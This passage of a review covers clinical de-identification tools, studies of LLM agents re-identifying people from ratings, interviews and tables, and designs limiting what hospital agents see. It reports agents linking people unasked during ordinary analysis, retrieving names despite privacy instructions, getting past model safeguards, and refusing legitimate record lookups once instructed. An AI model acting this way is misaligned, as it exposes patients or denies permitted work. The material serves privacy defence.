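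Burkin also used discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, replacing the underscores with invented identifiers. The cautious combination found 95.3% of them. Another rule-based tool, Philter, scored 99.4%, but an identifier counted as found if the tool marked any part of it. Philter covered only 83% of the identifiers' characters, so fragments of names could remain.

Using a language model to check detected identifiers gave mixed results. Burkin let Gemma 4 reject some of the trained detector's findings, but never places or organisations. On the nursing notes, this raised precision from 54% to 71%, while recall fell from 98.9% to 98.2%. But when Gemma 4 reviewed its own findings, it discarded about a quarter of the real identifiers. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 arrangements with several model calls, and none had a better F1 than a single call with the improved prompt.

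The most favourable result comes from Erlangen, Germany. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) combined 13 detectors and replaced whatever any of them marked in 400 German discharge letters. Only one of 2,800 mentions of a person remained. In a newsletter article of the same title, Maier (2026) concluded that with enough detectors, pseudonymising clinical text "has become very safe".

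That is a fair description of how well the system removed names from these letters, but it is too strong for the letters as a whole. The letters were already de-identified, so the researchers had inserted the names themselves. They left the dates in, and they point out that anyone releasing such text would need to shift them. At least one identifier that the system was supposed to replace remained in 9.5% of the letters, affecting 13.3% of the patients.

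The researchers also tried to match letters about the same person by their wording. This almost never worked after cleaning, but it worked in only 2.7% of attempts on the original letters, so the test is little evidence that cleaning protects patients. On a collection of company e-mails, matching worked 72% of the time before cleaning and 0.9% afterwards, or 3.9% if the attacker trained a model for the task. When the researchers replaced a name only if two detectors agreed, the number of names left in the e-mails rose from 152 to 1,816.

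| Study | Text | Identifiers counted | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maier and colleagues | German discharge letters | People's names | 99.98% |
| Burkin, cautious combination | Nursing notes | All HIPAA types | 98.9% |
| Burkin, cautious combination | Refilled MIMIC-IV summaries | All HIPAA types | 95.3% |
| Palacios and colleagues, improved prompt | Ten relabelled cancer notes | HIPAA types and local terms | 98% |
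| Palacios and colleagues, original prompt | Ten relabelled cancer notes | HIPAA types and local terms | 85% |
| Posada and colleagues, best language model | Varied Stanford notes | Locations | 66% |

Much of the gap between these results comes from what the researchers counted. Names are generally easier to detect than places and local abbreviations. The source of the identifiers also matters, because Maier and colleagues inserted theirs and Burkin's summaries contained generated ones, which may be more regular than what a hurried doctor types. A hospital therefore can't assume that a published recall figure will hold for its own notes. It needs to label a sample of them, have someone check the tool's apparent false alarms, and count how many patients still have any identifier in their notes.

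### What cleaning costs

A method with low precision can still remove little ordinary text. Nearly half of the deletions that Burkin's cautious combination made in the nursing notes were wrong, but it removed only 0.57% of the ordinary text because identifiers were rare. By contrast, Maier and colleagues' 13 detectors altered about 13% of the ordinary words in the German letters.

When a tool wrongly removes words from a clinical note, the harm depends on which words it removes. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) had a computer scientist and a physician judge whether 500 wrong removals from each of several tools had changed the clinical meaning. On referral letters to rheumatologists in Alberta, the number that changed the meaning ranged from 14 for a pair of trained detectors to 89 for the language model Llama 3.3. On hospital discharge summaries,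 it ranged from 252 to 444. Physicians rated most of these changes as high impact.

Those counts can mislead because the tools made very different numbers of mistakes. On the Alberta letters, Llama wrongly removed 2,404 words or word fragments, and the pair of detectors wrongly removed 29,609. Llama looked worse in the samples of 500, but it probably made about half as many clinically important removals overall. If the samples were typical, Llama made about 430 and the detectors about 830.

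An agent working from de-identified notes cannot recover clinical details that the de-identification software removed. If the software removed "borderline sugars" from patient 417's discharge summary, the agent would lose evidence that her blood sugar was a concern before the operation.

### Details that are hard to list

A patient can still be recognisable from a note that contains no names, dates or places. Casey and colleagues searched about 89,000 discharge summaries from the Edinburgh area for indirect identifiers and sorted them into six groups: unusual diseases or events, social circumstances, locations and organisations, mental health, police involvement, and crime. When one indirect identifier appeared, others often followed in later reports, so the risk grows over a patient's timeline. Baroud, Raithel and colleagues (2025) labelled nine categories of indirect identifiers in 100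 discharge summaries from an earlier version of MIMIC, considering what might allow relatives, acquaintances or medical staff to recognise a patient.

Software can remove indirect identifiers that people have defined in advance. *Morpheus* (2026), a local system for Greek notes, removed 2,781 of the 2,977 indirect identifiers in its test (93%). Rare details that could identify a patient are harder to find. In *Evaluating LLMs' Potential to Identify Rare Patient Identifiers in Patient Health Records* (Falis, Gruber and colleagues, 2025), a language model searched for such details. It found some real risks, but many of the passages it flagged were false alarms or would not have identified anyone.

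A clinical note alone may not show whether a detail identifies the patient. Whether "injured by a falling church bell" does so depends on how many people have had that accident and whether a newspaper reported it. A language model can therefore suggest passages for staff to review, but deleting everything it flags would remove a lot of harmless text. Even a correct deletion can remove clinical information, since the sentence about the bell also records how the patient was injured.

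## Testing whether an agent can re-identify patients

The most direct way to test whether de-identified records still identify anyone is to try to re-identify them. Researchers have done this for decades by linking records about the same person from different sources. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported that birth date, sex and postcode together single out about 87% of people in the US. Sweeney also identified the governor of Massachusetts in medical records that had no names. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the design of HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule to these findings. A few years after Sweeney's report, two researchers matched some of the film ratings that Netflix had published without customers' names to public profiles on the film site IMDb, and they needed only a handful of ratings per person.

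Those attacks required specialists to write matching software and check candidate matches by hand. An agent can do both from a request in plain English. Most experiments that measure how well agents do this use data about films, web searches or interviews, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which data and model were used.

### What agents changed

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack with agents. They drew 1,000 customers at random and gave the agent a few of one customer's ratings, roughly what an acquaintance might know. To make the clues less exact, they changed about half of these ratings by one star and moved the dates by up to 21 days. The agent then had to find the matching history among the 1,000. It had general instructions but no matching formula or web access.

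| Ratings known | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.0% | 97.3% | 98.3–98.8% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 97.3% | 90.5–91.8% |
| 2 | 79.2% | 53.3% | 56.0–60.2% |

The older method's results are given as a range because the researchers ran it with two allowances for wrong dates. With eight ratings, every method identified nearly everyone. With two, GPT-5 did much better than the older method, while Claude 4.5 did slightly worse and varied widely between samples, often because it did not narrow several candidates down to one. The language models therefore did not consistently improve accuracy, but they removed the need for a person to design the attack. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Claude 4.5.

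Ko and colleagues also gave a web-searching agent 40 search histories from a set that AOL released in 2006. They chose histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. This result does not give a success rate for search histories in general, because the researchers selected promising cases and nobody knows how many of the 40 people could be identified.

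A hospital may learn more from the tests in which nobody asked the agent to identify anyone. Ko and colleagues built 60 pairs of invented tables, each with ten records, and put exactly one person in both tables of a pair. The tables shared five columns, none of them a direct identifier. In one version, the user asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 still linked the shared person in 14 to 16 of 20 cases, depending on the type of clue, and GPT-5 did so in zero to five. When the user asked for people who appeared in both tables, GPT-5 found the match in 16 to 18 of 20 cases.

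Ten-row tables make matching easy, and the researchers wrote tasks that needed both tables, which encourages an agent to join them. Hospital questions often need two tables as well. For example, an analyst might give an agent a coded research table and a clinic's named appointment list, and ask whether missed appointments predict readmission. The agent may answer by matching rows, which attaches a name to each coded record it matches.

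Other researchers have tested whether agents can re-identify people from free text. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used ordinary agents with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications, and found that the models' safeguards did not reliably prevent this. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, judged that their agent had correctly named nine of 33 scientists in the same collection and had probably named two wrongly. Neither study had the scientists' true identities to check against, so people had to judge whether each match was right.

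Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose identities were known because they had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, the agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly. These users were easier to identify than most because they had not tried hard to stay anonymous.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, built a larger test set in which each person's identity was known. They found 822 people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, then used a language model to write a fictional interview with each, based on the person's website. They removed names and other direct identifiers from the interviews and blocked search results from the Reddit forum. The best five of 15 combinations of model and settings named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews.

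For the six strongest combinations with web search, only 18% to 45% of all the proposed names were right, but 89% to 97% of those the model marked as high confidence were right. An attacker could discard the rest. Once a search had returned a page naming the right person, the model identified them 91% of the time. The hard part was finding the page, so someone with little about them online is much safer. When Wen and Li ran a smaller model on Anthropic's 1,250 real interviews, they could verify matches for only 43 (3.4%).

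### Masking and privacy instructions

Wen and Li then tested defences on 143 of the invented interviews. They chose only interviews that at least one of 12 combinations had already solved, so the starting accuracy was high.

| Defence | Mean accuracy of the 12 attackers |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking named people, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that earlier attacks suggested were risky | 35.1% |
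| Replacing personal details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Telling the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

Masking alone left 85.3% of the interviews identifiable by at least one attacker. It changed only 0.42% of the characters, because the clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a length of time. The equivalent in a clinical note might be an operation, a complication and the number of days between them.

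False details worked better, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. In health records, false details could also mislead later readers, as invented substitutes for identifiers can. Removing risky passages worked about as well as false details and changed 2.64% of the characters.

The privacy instruction had the largest average effect but also the least consistent one. Two of the combinations named nobody after receiving it, while Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 47.6%. In 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the agent had already retrieved the right one during its search, and 58% of them still described the person's distinguishing details. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored zero, yet it had retrieved the name in 62% of the interviews. Anyone testing a hospital's agent therefore needs to read its searches and stored results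 as well as its answers. The instruction also does not protect against an outsider with a copy of the records, since that person writes the instructions.

In Ko and colleagues' ordinary analysis tasks, such an instruction cut Claude 4.5's linkage rate from 77% to 7%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 97% to 92%. When the user asked the agent to locate a specific person, however, completion fell from 99% to 45%. Clinical agents routinely locate one person's records in several tables, so the same instruction could make them refuse legitimate requests.

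### Tests on patient records

Tests on real health records are less common, and none of the three described here let an agent search the web for a patient. The three also differed greatly in how much help they gave the attacker.

Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, trained two small neural networks to match notes about heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York with the patients' profiles, which could include a birth date, an address and a record number. Even after the best of three cleaning tools masked more than 20% of the text, the system picked the right patient from several thousand for 9% of the notes. About half of the successes on heavily masked notes relied on indirect identifiers. For example, one patient was the only person in the database with a particular combination of age, gender and city.

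The 9% probably overstates the risk for an average note, because the researchers chose a note for each patient that repeated many details from the profile. That choice, along with letting the system read more of each note, raised its accuracy in training from 5% to 90%. The attacker also needed to train the system on thousands of notes cleaned by the same tool.

Jiang and colleagues used a larger and more ordinary collection, 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, also in New York. They removed identifiers with Philter and trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area, and the year and month of the note. The model predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time, but the month much less often.

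The simulated attacker looks up the predicted facts in a list of all the patients and picks someone at random from those who match. The chance of success is therefore

chance of naming the right patient = chance that all the predictions are right × (1 ÷ number of patients who match)

As a hypothetical example, if all six predictions were right for 10% of notes and 30 patients shared those values, the chance of identifying the right patient would be 0.10 × 1/30, or about 0.33%. Jiang and colleagues' highest figure was 0.34%, or roughly one patient in 300. Always guessing the most common value for each fact would have given 0.0091%.

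Another test measured how well a model could tell which borough a patient came from, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The model scored 82.8 on the original notes, 78.4 on the cleaned ones, and 58.6 when given only the diagnosis. Removing the listed identifiers took away little of the information about where patients lived, because illness, insurance and daily life differ between neighbourhoods.

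The paper's extrapolation to the whole country is much weaker. Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% to 278 million urban US residents and arrive at "over 800,000" people exposed. The multiplication gives about 945,000, but neither number is a sound estimate. The success rate depends on how many people match, so a list ten times as long with the same mix of patients would cut it to about a tenth. The calculation also assumes that an attacker has a de-identified note about every resident and a list that includes the dates of their notes. A voter register has no such dates, though an insurer's files would.

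Jiang and colleagues estimate that about 170 patients in MIMIC-IV could be re-identified, based on a count of roughly 51,000 people. The current version has discharge summaries for 145,915 patients, so the estimate would rise to about 500 if the same rate held. But the simulated attacker was weak, because it used a small model and six coarse facts and ignored anything unusual in the note. Jiang and colleagues expect an agent with web search to do better, but they did not test one.

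Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivMeSA*, studied what a clinical agent reveals about a patient when it asks for help. A small model inside the hospital manages an emergency patient and consults a stronger model outside. The researchers replayed the visits of 100 MIMIC patients who had each come to the emergency department three to ten times. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, acted as the attacker and collected clues from the outgoing messages, such as age, sex, symptoms and vital signs. The researchers then counted how many of the department's 205,504 patients matched the clues.

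Although the local model, Gemma 4 12B, was instructed to give age ranges and leave out registration details, the clues from a single visit matched ten or fewer patients in 48% of cases. When clues from all of a patient's visits were combined, they matched ten or fewer patients for 92% of patients, and only one for the typical patient. With a weaker local model, Granite 4.2 8B, the figures were 74% and 99%. Software that rewrote each message before it left the hospital cut the share for combined visits from 92% to 8% with Gemma, but only from 99% to 91% with Granite. The share fell to zero only after Wang and colleagues trained the local models to limit what all their messages revealed together.

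| Study | What the attacker has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Patient profiles and cleaned notes to learn from | Right patient for 9% of selected notes |
| Jiang and colleagues | A complete patient list with six facts each | Right patient for at most 0.34% |
| Wang and colleagues | A registry with clinical details, and messages from every visit | Ten or fewer candidates for 92–99% of patients, without training or rewriting |

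The percentages differ mainly because the attackers differ. Few outsiders have a registry that includes each patient's pulse on arrival, and a shortlist of ten does not identify the patient. But repeated visits narrow the list of possible patients whichever registry is used. The earlier calculation about k-anonymity showed the same effect, which appears here in the histories of real patients.

### From film ratings to patients

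Findings from film ratings and the biographies of people who advertise themselves on Reddit may not apply to patients. That depends on how distinctive a patient's record is and whether someone outside the hospital holds a matching record with a name on it.

Prescription histories resemble Netflix histories in how distinctive they are. A Netflix history lists films with scores and dates, much as a prescription history lists drugs with doses and dates, and each person has rated or taken only a tiny fraction of what is available. Two patients may both take a common blood pressure tablet, but they are unlikely to have started it in the same month, switched drugs in the same week and broken a wrist the following spring.

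In 2016 Australia's federal health department published 30 years of medical and prescription claims for a tenth of the population, nearly three million people, and anyone could download them (*Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off*, 2019). In *Health Data in an Open World*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) found that a few mundane facts were often enough to isolate one patient, and that they could name some patients from public information. They also found that making the data coarser or adding random errors helped only gradually and made the data much less useful. Australia's privacy regulator nevertheless concluded that the patients were not "reasonably identifiable", so a successful re-identification test may not lead to a legal finding that patients are identifiable.

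The objection is stronger on the second point. Film fans post their ratings under their own names, but few people publish the dates of their blood tests, so the rates in Wen and Li's study are probably far too high for a typical patient. They may be more accurate for someone whose accident made the news, or who writes about a rare disease online, like the patient the French investigator found through Facebook.

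For everyone else, the more likely attacker is a relative, employer or insurer who already knows some dates. With an agent, a curious relative can do the matching that once required a specialist. The relative still needs to know the dates, unless someone has also connected the agent to named records.

### Designing a test

A hospital testing its own records has a large advantage over outside researchers because it knows which patient each record belongs to and can check every guess. It still has to decide what the attacker knows, which people the attacker can choose from and how to measure success.

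The result of a re-identification test can depend on what the attacker is assumed to know. In *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026) tried to match anonymised court cases to a list of 1,268. An attacker with only basic facts about each case ranked the right one first 5% of the time. This rose to 97% when the attacker had a list of keywords for each case, although the released text was the same. A hospital should therefore test against several attackers and describe each one, for example a neighbour who knows a patient's age and one visit, an insurer with dated claims, and an agent with web search.

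Testing whether an agent can re-identify patients through web search is awkward, because a search query built from a real note discloses part of the note to the search company. Testers can use notes from volunteers who agree to this disclosure, or follow Wen and Li and write fictional notes about people whose identities the testers know.

Someone inside the hospital may also have the original notes, and can search them for a phrase from a de-identified note to find the patient's name. Lison and Anderson (2025), in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, indexed nearly 14,000 European court cases and found that 93% of distinct eight-word phrases occurred in only one case. They had a language model reword rare phrases until a search no longer led back to a single document. Asking the model to rewrite the whole text without listing those phrases removed only 40%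 to 50% of the direct links. Even the targeted method did not stop an attacker who compared meanings instead of words. An agent with access to both the original and de-identified notes can compare meanings too, so rewording is weak protection against it.

A longer list of candidates makes the right person harder to find, and the patient may not be on the list at all. Lermen and colleagues point out that when few of the targets are on the list, most guesses will be wrong. Suppose an agent correctly names half of the patients who are on an outside list and wrongly names 2% of those who are not. The table applies these invented rates to 1,000 records.

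| Patients on the outside list | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 50 | 18 | 74% |
| 10 | 5 | about 20 | 20% |

For simplicity, the example assumes that the agent never confuses two people who are both on the list. Precision is now calculated over the names the agent proposes and recall over all 1,000 patients, so recall in the table falls from 50% to 0.5%. Reporting only one of these figures can mislead. An agent that names three patients out of 10,000 and gets all three right has perfect precision and almost no recall, but three people have lost their privacy. The test should also let the agent decline to answer, since a real attacker would want it to.

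Huang and colleagues propose conformal auditing, which accounts for patients whom an attacker has narrowed down to two or three people. Counting only correct names misses these patients. For each note, the method produces a list of candidates that contains the true patient with a probability the auditor chooses, such as 90%.

Suppose a hospital runs an attack on 99 notes whose patients it knows. For each note, the attacking software ranks the candidates and gives each one a probability. The auditor adds up these probabilities from the top of the ranking down to and including the true patient, which gives 99 totals. The 90th smallest total, say 0.85, becomes the cut-off. For a new note, the auditor goes down the ranking and keeps candidates as long as the running total does not exceed 0.85. If the top five candidates have probabilities of 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the running totals are 0.50,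 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00, so the list contains the first three patients.

The guarantee comes from the order of the totals. If the new note resembles the 99 earlier ones, its total is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the true patient is on the list. In general, with *n* known notes and a permitted error rate of *α*, the cut-off is the total in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

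Greater certainty that the list includes the right person requires a longer list. For court cases released with more of their indirect identifiers hidden, the median list had one name at 90% certainty, four at 95% and 19 at 99%. A hospital could, for example, hold back any note whose list has fewer than 11 names at 95%, which would roughly match the 0.09 risk threshold in guidance from Ontario's privacy commissioner. But the length of a list doesn't determine the chance of identification, because some names on it can be more likely than others. In the example with three names, the attacker would put a 50% probability on the first.

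The guarantee also holds only on average over many notes, so the overall rate could be 90% while the rate for patients with rare diseases is much lower. It requires the true patient to be among the candidates, and it applies only to the attack and the type of text that the auditor used to set the cut-off. Huang and colleagues used ten blog posts per author to set a cut-off meant to include the right author 95% of the time. When they then gave the attacker only one post per author, the lists contained the right author 83.5% of the time. A hospital would have to repeat the audit whenever a new model, prompt or source of outside information made a different attack possible.

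A long list of possible matches can mean that a note is safe, but it can also result from a weak attack. In the keyword test on court cases, a plain text search produced lists with a median length of one. When a language model first reduced each document to a few clues, the median rose to 20 because the clues left out useful words. An auditor who had tried only the language model would have thought the documents much safer than they were. Huang and colleagues use a clinical summary to explain their method, but they tested it on court cases, biographies and blogs, so nobody yet knows how long the lists would be for hospital notes.

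### What an attack would cost

Large re-identification attacks used to be expensive because they required skilled work. Lermen and colleagues spent between $1 and $4 on each online profile their agent investigated, and less than $2,000 on all their agent experiments. A patient's chart may be much longer than a forum profile and so cost more to read, but these figures allow a rough estimate of what an attack on patient records would cost.

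Suppose an agent is given 10,000 de-identified records and proposes names for 500 of the patients, and 90% of those names are correct. These figures are illustrative, since no study has measured how often an agent proposes names for patients or how often those names are correct.

- **Total cost:** 10,000 × $1 to $4 = $10,000 to $40,000
- **Correct identifications:** 500 × 0.90 = 450
- **Cost of each correct identification:** about $22 to $89

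Most of the money is spent on the 9,500 records from which the agent names no one, so the cost per correct identification depends heavily on how many patients the agent can name. If it named only 50, with the same accuracy, each of the 45 correct identifications would cost about $222 to $889. A blackmailer may consider that a small expense, even if it is too much for a marketing company.

In the original example, the other 50 names would be wrong. The attacker might not know which ones, and those 50 people would have somebody else's medical history attached to their names.

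## Limiting what the agent can see and send out

The cost estimates above assume an agent that can read every record and search the web. A hospital controls both kinds of access. It can keep patients' data away from the model altogether, let the model read whole charts, or choose something in between. More access makes the agent more useful but also increases the amount of patient data it could leak.

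| What the model receives | Where patients' data go | Can the agent build a patient timeline? |
|---|---|---|
| Table and column names | They stay in the hospital's database | It can write the query but cannot read the result |
| Totals and averages | Only statistics reach the model | No |
| Individual records, in a secure research environment without web access | They stay in the environment | Yes |
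| Individual records, through an outside service | They go to a company under contract | Yes |

### Sending only table and column names

CELEC, a system from Duke University, gives the model the structure of the database but none of its contents (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reliable Curation of EHR Dataset via Large Language Models under Environmental Constraints*). The software sends the user's question to OpenAI's o3 model, along with the table names, the column names and data types, and two similar questions with the SQL that answers them. The model writes a query, and CELEC runs it on the institution's own computers and shows the result to the user but not to the model.

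CELEC answered 81% of 707 questions correctly on a demonstration version of MIMIC-IV. The researchers had removed questions that the database could not answer, so the test doesn't show whether CELEC would recognise such a question. Without the two examples, accuracy fell to 50%. Most of the 4,866 stored examples came from the same benchmark as the test questions, so a hospital with different tables would probably have to write its own examples to get similar accuracy.

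Patient data can still reach the model in two ways. First, the user may type a patient's name into the question. Second, when a query fails, CELEC sends the database's error message to the model and asks it to try again. Some databases include the value that caused the error in that message, such as text they could not convert into a number. Retrying with the error message raised accuracy from 79% to 81%. A hospital can reduce both risks by checking questions for names and removing values from error messages.

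For patient 417, the model could write a query that lists her tests, drugs and hospital stays in date order. A person would have to notice the raised HbA1c in the list and read the discharge summary, because the model could see neither. This design suits analysts who want counts or cohorts and can check the results themselves. It protects patients' privacy from the company that runs the model, but does not limit what the analyst sees.

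### Sending only totals and averages

In *Query, Don't Train*, researchers at the drug company Novo Nordisk used a language-model agent to predict whether a patient with type 2 diabetes would return to hospital within 30 days (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2025). The agent reads that patient's record and then queries the database for statistics about groups of similar patients, such as how many of them returned. Before each query runs, a second language model checks that the query summarises at least two patients.

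The method's F1 was 0.70, compared with 0.69 for TabPFN, a prediction model that reads other patients' individual records, and 0.52 for the language model without the database. The difference between the method and TabPFN is much smaller than the variation between test rounds, so on this task the restriction reduced accuracy little, if at all. But the restriction doesn't protect the patient whose future the agent predicts, because the agent sends that person's record to the model.

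Two patients is also a very low minimum. If the average HbA1c of two people is 6.5% and a colleague knows that one of them has 6.2%, the colleague can work out that the other has 6.8%. Stoisser and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is open to inference attacks and write that a working system would enforce it with a firewall instead of a language model.

Raising the minimum does not solve the problem. Suppose a database hides every count below 10. An agent asks how many patients have a certain diagnosis and gets 12. It asks again, excluding men born in 1941, and gets 11. Both answers are above the minimum, but together they show that exactly one man born in 1941 has the diagnosis. A neighbour who knows that only one man in the data was born in 1941, and knows who he is, can then work out his diagnosis.

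Rounding to the nearest five would turn both answers into 10. But if the true counts were 13 and 12, the database would return 15 and 10, and the neighbour would still learn that the man was in the group.

The database could refuse the second query, but to do so reliably, it would have to compare each new query with every earlier one, including queries from other people who might share their answers. Agents make this harder because they routinely make overlapping queries. For example, an agent might count patients with diabetes, notice that some have no birth year, and count again without them. The checker in *Query, Don't Train* has rules against repeated and overlapping queries, but the researchers measured how well the system predicted readmission, not how many such queries the checker caught.

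### Adding noise to the answers

Differential privacy deals with the subtraction problem by adding random error to each answer. It is a mathematical limit on how much one patient's record can affect what anyone sees. A method *M* of answering queries satisfies it if, for any two databases *D* and *D′* that differ in one patient's record, and for any set of possible answers *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

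A smaller value of ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, changing one person's record can make any result at most e (about 2.72) times as likely. If the neighbour had thought there was a 10% chance that the man had the diagnosis, the answers could raise that to at most 23%.

One patient can change a count by at most one, so the standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero) with a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε. At ε = 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and the published count is within three of the true count about 95% of the time.

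That works for a single query. But if the database added fresh noise of this size every time, an agent could ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, which would cut the error to about 0.14 and reveal the true count. So all the queries have to share a single privacy budget, ε.

| Queries sharing ε = 1 equally | Standard deviation of each count |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 71 |
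| 100 | 141 |

With two queries, the difference between the answers has a standard deviation of 4, which hides the one-patient gap between 12 and 11. But an error of 141 makes a count of 12 meaningless, while it changes a count of 20,000 by less than 1%. The noise is therefore largest relative to the small counts in studies of rare diseases, whose patients also have the most to fear from re-identification. More elaborate accounting can limit the growth in noise to roughly the square root of the number of queries, if a tiny chance of a larger leak is allowed.

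Agents use up a privacy budget quickly because they work by trial and error. If a hospital let an agent take 50 turns, as in the EHR-Complex test, and the agent ran a count on each turn, the noise added to each count would have a standard deviation of 71. The hospital can save most of the budget by having the agent correct its SQL on invented records and run only the finished query on real ones. It also has to decide whose queries share a budget, since two colleagues with separate budgets can compare answers.

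Differential privacy cannot produce a useful timeline for a single patient, because the timeline has to depend on that patient's record and differential privacy adds noise to hide that dependence.

### Reading records in a closed environment

An agent has to read individual records to build a timeline, and a secure research environment lets it do so without the records leaving that environment. Without web access, the agent cannot run the kind of searches that identified people from clues in several of the re-identification tests, and it cannot send part of a note to a search company.

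*Large language models as synthetic clinical experts to inform longitudinal rare-disease modeling* (2026), a German study, used data from SMArtCARE, a registry of people with spinal muscular atrophy. Although the registry had anonymised the data, the researchers ran their language models only inside secure computing environments. That seems sensible, since a Facebook group for the same disease led the French investigator to a patient.

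The hospital has to host the model itself, and a model small enough to run on its machines may make more mistakes. Staff also have to check a wider range of outputs. They can easily spot a count of two in a table, but an agent can also write pages of text in which one sentence describes a recognisable patient, or produce code or charts that contain patients' values.

All of this depends on outputs passing through the check. medConfidential, a British group that campaigns on the privacy of medical records, reports in *The Adolescent Health Study* that the analysis platform of UK Biobank, a volunteer research project, let users download all the data.

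### Sending records to an outside service

An outside service can give a hospital access to stronger models than it could run itself, but the hospital must send patients' text to another company. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of how AI systems reach diagnoses, used both outside and self-hosted models. For 96 heart patients at a Chinese teaching hospital, the researchers removed identifiers on a local workstation and then sent the text to outside models under "zero data retention", an agreement that the provider won't keep it. For 96 patients from MIMIC-IV, they used only models they hosted themselves, to comply with the dataset's terms, which can rule out a model regardless of its accuracy.

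Zero retention means that the company does not keep the text after processing it, which reduces what thieves could steal later. The company's computers still process the text, and the hospital has to rely on the contract and any audits to know that it has been deleted. Small disclosures can also add up, as Wang and colleagues found when they combined a patient's messages from several emergency visits.

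The hospital can limit exposure by selecting records locally and sending only those the question requires. For patient 417, the agent would need her blood sugar tests, diabetes drugs and discharge summary, but not her psychiatric history. But the selection could leave out something relevant, such as a steroid prescription that raised her blood sugar.

### Training a model on the records

In all four designs, answering a question does not change the model. Training the model on the records is a separate decision. Training adjusts the model's parameters to fit the records, and the model may then reproduce part of a record for someone who never had access to the database. Closing the user's account or deleting the records would not reverse the training.

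In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, a team led from MIT, designed six tests for such leaks. They ran the tests on EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV to continue a patient's sequence of medical codes. The model does not read clinical notes.

| Test | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Gave the model the start of a record and compared its continuation with the real one | Longer prompts gave closer matches, but the best were mostly routine, normal laboratory results |
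| Sensitive diagnosis | Removed codes for a sensitive condition and checked whether the model produced them | Age alone revealed none, and longer prompts revealed more |
| Probing | Trained a classifier to find sensitive diagnoses in the model's internal summary of a patient | About as good as guessing |
| Membership | Compared the model's confidence on patients inside and outside the training data | No significant difference |
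| Perturbation | Changed the age in prompts that had revealed a diagnosis | In the examples shown, similar ages gave similar predictions, which suggests a general pattern |
| Subgroup | Gave the model an age and a code that occurs only once in the training data | Two worrying cases, though both codes already pointed to the sensitive condition |

In the test for sensitive diagnoses, the researchers flagged a patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the model's continuations. When they gave the model the first 50 codes of each record, they correctly flagged 202 patients with a mental health diagnosis, about 11% of those who had one, and 72% of their mental health flags were correct.

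These flags may come from ordinary medical inference rather than memorised patient records. For example, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations for a 48-year-old whose prompt mentioned little except a history of falls. The researchers found this suspicious because the prompt had no clear sign of alcohol abuse, but heavy drinking is a common cause of falls, so the model could have made the same guess about a patient who wasn't in its training data.

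Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, tested for memorisation by comparing patients in the training data with patients left out of it. They trained a small model on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients, then gave it just enough of a record to distinguish one patient from all others in the training data, and checked whether it produced a depression diagnosis that the patient had. At its best stage of training, the model did so in 16.4% of attempts for patients it had trained on and 16.8% for the others, so there was no sign of memorisation.

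The researchers also trained a version with a random label, A or B, at the end of each patient's record. Medical knowledge can't help predict a random label, so a model that guesses better than chance must have memorised some of the labels. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for the rest. A model they deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients scored 1.000. The results are generally reassuring, but less so for a hospital that trains a model for a long time on a small clinic's records.

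The risk also depends on how much an attacker already knows. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the MIT researchers, argues in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* that someone who needs the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests to extract anything already has protected data, and so has little reason to attack the model. This argument is convincing when the attacker is a stranger, but less so when it is an insurer that holds years of routine claims and wants to learn the one diagnosis missing from them.

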